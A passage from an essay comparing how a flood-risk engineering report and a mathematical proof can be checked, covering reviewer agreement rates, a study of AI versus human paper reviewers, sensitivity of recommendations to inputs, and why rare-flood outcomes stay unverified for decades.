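Experts on floods would also agree with each other less than First Proof's referees, who almost always agreed on whether a solution should pass. In the social science study, the average agreement between two reviewers was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the verdicts were yes or no and evenly split, two reviewers would have agreed about 83% of the time. With this much disagreement, it may be better to ask experts about one criticism at a time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*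 (2026), 45 scientists did this for reviews of papers in Nature and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism by an AI or human reviewer was correct, mattered, and had enough evidence behind it.

The flood report is easier to check than a proof in one respect. If the building cost is wrong by 10%, the recommendation probably still stands, whereas one false step can invalidate a proof. Readers can change each number in the report to see whether the advice changes. It probably would change with the height of the flood but not with the building cost, so the engineer should spend most of the time checking the flood height.

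No program can check the whole report the way Lean checks a proof. Engineers can run a second simulation and check the units, which is similar to the scaling test that exposed the error in First Proof's 4D. They can't prove that future rainfall will resemble past rainfall. The town's residents should decide how much risk to accept.

The town may also never learn whether the advice was good. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has only a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years, so a wall that is too low would probably stand for three decades without anyone finding out. A developer training a model on such reports couldn't wait for the floods, and would have to reward the model for reports that readers approve.
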